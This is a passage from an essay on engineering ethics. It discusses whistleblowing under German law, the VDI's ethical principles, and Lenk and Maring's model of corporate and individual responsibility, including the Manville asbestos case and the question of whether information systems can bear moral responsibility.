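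German engineers were slow to follow the American example. Ropohl led a survey through the newspaper of the Association of German Engineers (VDI) that promised anonymity to anyone who reported ethical violations, but received only nine relevant cases. His account of engineers who keep quiet for fear of dismissal suggests why so few cases were reported, though some people concluded that all was well in Germany.

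In one of the nine cases, an electronics specialist doubted the reliability of a safety device for the nuclear power station at Kalkar, and his firm replied that other systems would catch any errors. When he went to the public and to the technical inspection association, the firm dismissed him without notice and threatened him with a penalty of half a million marks. It then sued him and lost, because the court held that he was entitled to call the reactor dangerous. The judgment protected his freedom of speech, but as far as Lenk knew, the firm changed nothing at the plant.

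The VDI adopted ethical principles in 2001. In the preface to *Ethische Grundsätze des Ingenieurberufs* (2002), its president presented them as help for engineers in judging conflicts of responsibility. An undated edition puts human rights and environmental protection before benefit, the public good before private interests, and "sufficient safety" before economy. Safety has degrees, so engineers must still decide how much is sufficient. The ranking resembles Lenk's, which is unsurprising, since he had spent over two decades in a group of philosophers concerned with technology and ethics.

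In the preamble, the VDI also promised advice, mediation and protection. Ropohl complained that by 2008 it had done nothing to keep this promise. He largely agreed with Lenk on remedies. He wanted a neutral commission or ombudsman, a fund for engineers in financial difficulty, and unconditional protection against dismissal for those who refused work or alerted the public for reasons of conscience.

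At that time, German courts generally did not excuse employees who broke confidentiality for reasons of conscience. The Whistleblower Protection Act (*Hinweisgeberschutzgesetz*), in force since July 2023, now forbids employers to dismiss or otherwise punish people for a protected report. If someone is disadvantaged after reporting and claims that this is a reprisal, the employer must prove that it had other reasons. Firms with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting office, but employees may go directly to an external one, such as the office at the Federal Office of Justice. Employees may go public only under stricter conditions, for example if the external office has not acted in time or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

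The engineer at the Congress Hall had no discreet authority to turn to. An engineer in his position might find one today, but the Act mainly protects reports of breaches of the law in specified fields, and a dangerous decision does not always break a law. On the evening before the Challenger launch, Mulloy argued that no rule set a minimum temperature. If an engineer in Germany disclosed a comparable danger today, the Act might not protect her even if all of Lenk's priority rules supported the disclosure.

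## Can organisations be morally responsible, and what is left to their members?

People readily say that Ford or BART did wrong, not only that some of their managers did. Lenk and Maring asked whether this could be literally true. They thought Western ethics had dealt almost entirely with individuals, although companies, associations and states make more and more of the important decisions in an industrial society. Two problems in particular are difficult for an ethics of individuals to deal with.

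### Dilution and accumulation

The dilution problem is that the more people work together, the smaller each one's responsibility seems to become. In *Engineering, Management, and Ethics*, Lenk and Maring mention the DC-10, an airliner with a dangerous lock on its cargo door. In 1972, three factory inspectors approved modifications to the lock although nobody had done the work. A Turkish DC-10 crashed near Paris in 1974. When three people inspect the same door, each can assume that another has checked it.

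Responsibility can be diluted even when no one is careless. Ropohl points out that specialists who work together may be unable to tell who should have noticed a danger, and this is true even of a team of three. In his example in Maring's volume, one engineer asks the right question without knowing the answer, a second has an idea he would never have had without the question, and a third remembers how he once made something similar work.

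In the accumulation problem, many people act independently, and the harm comes only from the sum of their acts. The best-known example is the overused commons, which the American ecologist Garrett Hardin described in 1968. Suppose twenty herders share a pasture that can feed a hundred cows. A herder who adds a cow keeps all the profit from it but bears only about a twentieth of the damage to the grass. Each herder therefore adds cows, and together they ruin the pasture.

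Lenk (1998), in *Distributability Problems and Challenges to the Future Resolution of Responsibility Conflicts*, retells a story with the same structure. Some wine-growers wanted to thank their vicar with a barrel of wine, and each agreed to pour in two litres of his best. The first glass they served him was pure water. Each had evidently relied on the others' wine to hide his own water. Lenk asks whether everybody was responsible, or nobody, or each to some degree. Blame is easier to assign here than in the commons, because every wine-grower broke a promise and is to blame for that, however little his two litres mattered, whereas a herder who adds one cow may have broken no rule.

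### Persons, corporations or systems

The traditional view is that only persons can be morally responsible, because a company cannot intend or regret anything and people have to do so on its behalf. Lenk and Maring conceded that a parliament "acts" only because its members vote, and that its action may be a social fiction. German law partly reflects the traditional view. As Lenk described it, a company is liable under civil law for damage caused by those who act for it, but criminal law does not treat it as an offender. If the traditional view is right, certain people are responsible for every wrong a company does, and the dilution of responsibility only makes them harder to find.

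The American philosopher Peter French argued in *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984) that a corporation is a moral person, much as it is a legal one. His argument starts from a company's internal decision structure, meaning its chain of authority and the rules that determine which decisions count as the company's. Three directors might vote for a merger, one to raise the share price, one to please a friend and one out of habit, while the company's reason may be that the merger fits a policy it adopted years ago. French concluded that the company has intentions that are not simply those of its directors.

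A third view places responsibility in technical systems. Klaus Haefner, a German specialist in computer education, wrote in 1984 that complex systems had completely overtaxed the individual. Nobody can follow every decision inside an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgment, so nobody can answer for how it works. He said these responsibilities were now in the systems. At a hearing in the German parliament, Bernd Beier, president of a society for medical computer law, called for a separate "system responsibility" but did not explain what it would consist of.

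Lenk and Maring agreed that insurers could work out who pays for computer errors. But insurance does not bring back someone killed in an accident, and it hardly makes anyone more careful. Lenk also feared that people would evade responsibility by claiming "the system did it".

Haefner's premise is nevertheless plausible. Ropohl accepted something close to it when he wrote in Maring's volume that nobody can personally answer for what happens at the level of a whole system. He concluded that institutions must take on more responsibility, whereas Haefner assigned it to the system. But the premise does not support Haefner's conclusion, because even if nobody can foresee a particular error, somebody decides to use a system whose errors nobody can foresee. The philosopher Paul Thompson, whose work Lenk discusses in connection with large technical projects, held that imposing a risk on others is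 itself an act for which people can be responsible, even when they were not willing to accept the harm that followed.

*Können Informationssysteme moralisch verantwortlich sein?* ("Can Information Systems Be Morally Responsible?"; Lenk 1989) put its title question to computer scientists in the journal *Informatik-Spektrum*. Lenk and Maring later returned to the subject, citing this article, and answered with a firm no. They thought it sensible to make computers more reliable but absurd to call them morally trustworthy, because computers are not moral beings and information systems are not social ones. They held that human beings must carry full responsibility for using or misusing these systems. They were less sure which human beings, and listed the programmer, the director of the computing centre, the entrepreneur and the politician, each with a question mark. They admitted that their thesis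 still needed to be worked out.

The computer scientist Busse (1999), in *Attribution von Verantwortung durch Metaphernanalyse*, also assumed that responsibility always lies with a human being and asked which one. He set aside broken hardware and ordinary programming errors and focused on a harder case, in which the computer does exactly what its designers specified but the specification does not suit an unforeseen situation. Busse remarked that calling the computer "responsible" in such a case need mean no more than calling a falling rock responsible for killing a hiker. His list of candidates is longer than Lenk and Maring's and includes the user, the client who ordered the program and the institution that runs it, so the dilution problem returns.

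### Lenk and Maring's model of levels

Lenk and Maring wanted to hold organisations responsible without excusing their members, so they separated two levels of action. An invented case shows how the levels are connected. The seven directors of a chemical company vote four to three to postpone replacing a corroded tank, and a clerk cancels the order for the new one.

1. **Individuals perform primary actions.** The directors raise their hands and the clerk sends a letter.
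2. **Through these, the organisation performs a secondary action.** The company postpones the replacement. It could not do so if nobody voted or wrote, but no director postponed it alone, and three of them tried to prevent it. Lenk and Maring call this level a social fiction because it depends on people recognising a vote as a decision. Its effects are real all the same, as the neighbours will find if the tank bursts.
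3. **The organisation is responsible for its secondary action.** This responsibility does not reduce to that of any one member. It may fall on the company, on certain members or on both, and anyone who blames a member has to justify this separately. The company's fault does not prove the clerk's.
4. **The organisation's responsibility activates that of the people who act for it.** Whenever the well-being of others is at stake, those who take part must answer for their own part. Lenk and Maring thought that corporate responsibility would otherwise be empty.

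The fourth step distinguishes the model from system responsibility. Lenk and Maring wanted corporate and individual responsibility to supplement each other, so that nobody could shift responsibility up to the company or down to the clerk. One of Lenk's priority rules places direct moral responsibility above a corporation's secondary responsibility.

Professional associations have some responsibilities that do not reduce to those of individuals. An association of engineers, for example, should ensure that the profession is properly trained. This is among its most important duties to the public, but one could hardly demand it of a single member, who has no power over the curriculum.

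Lenk and Maring distinguish a corporation's responsibility from the co-responsibility of a loose group. If five friends push a car into a river, the responsibility belongs entirely to those five people, and the group has none of its own. A corporation, by contrast, can remain responsible even after all its members have changed.

Each member's share of responsibility depends first on how the organisation makes decisions, for example by majority or unanimously. Under Lenk's working rules, a superior who delegates a task remains responsible for it, and nobody can delegate moral responsibility at all. Since co-responsibility grows with power and position, the four directors who voted to leave the tank in place bear more of it than the clerk, though being under orders does not excuse the clerk. The three who voted against this are not automatically free of responsibility, since they know of the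 danger and may be able to do something else about it.

Lenk thought that such judgments could be comparative but not expressed in percentages. One director may bear more responsibility than another, but it makes no sense to assign her 23 per cent of it. He had nevertheless begun working with Earl MacCormac, a former science adviser to the state of North Carolina, to relate a person's responsibility to their "strategic centrality" in a network, using mathematical methods for ranking influence. That work was unfinished, so the model of levels is more useful for rejecting members' excuses than for dividing responsibility among them.

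### Manville and its later directors

Lenk and Maring tested their idea on Manville, an American company that made asbestos in the 1930s. By their account, the company already knew that asbestos was harming its workers, who had unusually high rates of lung cancer and asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. It did not tell them, and it justified continued production by saying that asbestos was important to the armed forces and national security. The workers had no legal remedy until after the Second World War, and the board had long since changed by the time of the widely noticed court proceedings. Manville had to stay in business and use its profits to compensate surviving victims and the descendants of the dead.

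Manville's guilty directors had gone, and their successors had harmed nobody. If only persons can be morally responsible, nobody was left who owed the victims a moral answer for what had happened, though the victims might still have had a legal claim. A defender of this view could reply that the new directors had their own duty, because they knew about the victims and controlled the money. But the directors of other rich companies could also have paid. Manville's directors had a special duty because Manville had done the harm, so the reply relies on the corporate responsibility it was supposed to replace.

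A better reply for the defender is that whoever holds wealth gained by harming others ought to give it back. This explains the compensation without assuming that the corporation did wrong. But it also implies that the duty to compensate would disappear if Manville had lost its old profits in a bad investment and later earned new ones honestly. That seems wrong, though someone firmly committed to the traditional view might accept it.

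For French the case is simple, because the same moral person harmed the workers and later paid for it. But persons normally have rights as well as duties. If a company were a moral person in the full sense, a court would have to consider its right to life before dissolving it. In the engineering lecture that Maring printed, Lenk said he believed companies can be morally responsible, but he did not accept French's idea that they are moral persons. He gave no reasons there and called the matter open to discussion.

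The view that responsibility lies with "the system" fits the Manville case worst. The case was not too complex for anyone to understand. People in the company knew of the danger and kept quiet, and this view would have given them an excuse.

According to the model of levels, the original directors were personally responsible, and so was the company. Their successors were not to blame for the original harm. But the company remained responsible, and its responsibility activated theirs as soon as they had to decide how to treat the victims. Dragging out every claim until the claimant died would have been a wrong of their own. This is the most convincing of the four answers, because it explains both why the new directors had a special duty and why nobody should call them guilty of the poisoning. But Lenk and Maring do not prove it. On the decisive point, they only ask whether the firm is not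 still responsible, and add that doubt should favour the sufferer.

### Moral responsibility without a moral person

Lenk and Maring describe the responsibility of companies as moral "or analogous to moral", but they never settle which. If it is moral in the ordinary sense, a company should be able to understand a reproach and feel guilty, which seems to require a mind. If it is only analogous, they should specify which features of moral responsibility apply to companies.

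Lenk and Maring replied that the central problem is how to steer the conduct of corporations and the way they distribute decisions internally, not whether corporations are persons in a metaphysical sense. As an example they gave a sanction that French had proposed, publicly shaming a company. French named it after Hester Prynne, the heroine of Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel *The Scarlet Letter*, whom a court sentences to stand on the pillory and to wear the letter A for adultery for the rest of her life. Customers care about a company's reputation, so shaming can work where the law does not reach, and it can lead to a boycott. In June 1995, protests and a consumer boycott against an oil company prevented the sinking of the Brent Spar oil platform in the Atlantic.

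This shows that people can influence a company by treating it as responsible, but not that the company is responsible. A boycott would work just as well against a company that had done nothing wrong, and someone who holds that only persons are morally responsible can still support boycotts as useful. Lenk and Maring themselves noted that companies sometimes accept limits on emissions before the law requires it, often more for their image than for moral reasons. The aim of steering conduct also cannot explain why Manville owed something to these particular victims, although it explains why a court should deter other companies from hiding such dangers.

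Lenk's own concept of responsibility gives him a stronger defence. If all responsibility is an interpretation that people place on conduct, he can ask whether there are good reasons to extend it to companies, without having to find a hidden fact about them. There are several such reasons, since a company can receive a complaint, examine it by a regular procedure, change its rules and compensate those it has harmed. It does these things through people, but they may not be the people who caused the harm.

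He then has to explain why the same reasoning does not apply to computers, whose behaviour people can also steer. The model of levels contains an answer. A company acts only through persons, so holding it responsible activates the responsibility of someone who can understand the reproach. An information system contains no such person, so blame directed at it reaches nobody unless it passes to those who built or use the system, and then they are responsible. This answer is better than saying that computers are not moral beings, because companies without their members are not moral beings either. On this reading, "analogous to moral" has a fairly clear meaning. A company can owe an answer and make amends, as a person can, but it depends on persons for the understanding that morality requires. Lenk and Maring do not say this explicitly, though it fits their claim that personal responsibility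 remains the model for every other kind.

### Harm that no organisation caused

The model of levels helps with dilution because it allows responsibility to be assigned to the organisation and then traced back to its members. It helps much less with accumulation. Hardin's herders do not form an organisation, and the car drivers and factories whose exhaust gases damage a forest have made no joint decision. Lenk thought that people who contribute to such harm share responsibility for it, but that appeals to them would achieve little. He wanted sanctions, financial incentives and clear property rights, with as many laws as necessary and as much individual initiative as possible.

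Lenk examined two legal models. According to him, Japan introduced the first after the Minamata disease, a mass poisoning by industrial mercury. Courts could attribute damage to nearby polluters according to their estimated statistical contribution, and a company that disagreed had to prove that its emissions were harmless. Lenk liked that this rule could be applied and checked. But he pointed out that a polluter's being nearby does not prove that it caused the damage, and that the rule leaves open what to do about emissions too small to cause harm on their own.

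The second model makes all the relevant companies in a region jointly liable for the whole damage. A victim can sue any of them without proving which one did what, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. In effect, the law treats unconnected polluters as a single corporation. This helps victims, but it can recreate the original problem, because a company that shares the cost with nineteen others saves little by reducing its own pollution. Lenk saw this danger, especially where companies pay into a common fund, and suggested basing each company's contribution on the risk it creates.

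### Who should assess a technology?

Both models apply mainly after damage has occurred. Technology assessment is supposed to find such effects earlier, and Lenk and Maring regarded it as the real test of an ethics of responsibility. The VDI's guideline 3780 on the subject lists values such as functionality, economy, safety, health and environmental quality. Lenk and Maring welcomed the guideline but found it too general to settle conflicts between these values. They wanted assessment to accompany a product from planning until it goes out of service. They thought no single expert or institution could do this, so industry, government, universities and engineering associations all had to take part.

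Lenk and Maring adopted Ropohl's rule for dividing the work, a form of subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where a lower one cannot manage alone. An individual engineer remains personally responsible for whatever she can assess, and a company retains corporate responsibility for whatever it can assess. The state must help when individuals and organisations cannot solve a problem that matters to the common good.

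In Maring's volume, Ropohl gives some examples of how this could work. An engineer needs no special training to see that a railway line should not run past bedroom windows. If she suspects that the radiation from an electronic device is harmful but cannot judge this herself, her company should have specialists investigate. When mobile phones spread, the engineers could have foreseen that people would disturb one another, but neither they nor their employers could decide where phoning should be allowed, because that required rules for everyone.

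An advantage of the rule is that those who know a technology earliest and best assess it first. It also avoids purely political control of technology, which Lenk and Maring expected to fail because, as Ropohl observed, more than three quarters of technical development takes place in business and industry. But a lower level may be able to assess a danger and still be unwilling to act on the result. Manville discovered without the state's help that asbestos was harmful, and its own engineer had warned the company at the Berlin Congress Hall. If the state steps in only where companies are incapable, it will miss the cases in which they know the danger and conceal it. It therefore needs some way to check assessments that companies are able to make themselves.

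The state can have an interest in the result too, particularly when it runs a large technical project itself. For such projects Lenk called for moral checks and controls modelled on the separation of powers, so that those who decide on a project are not the only ones who judge it.
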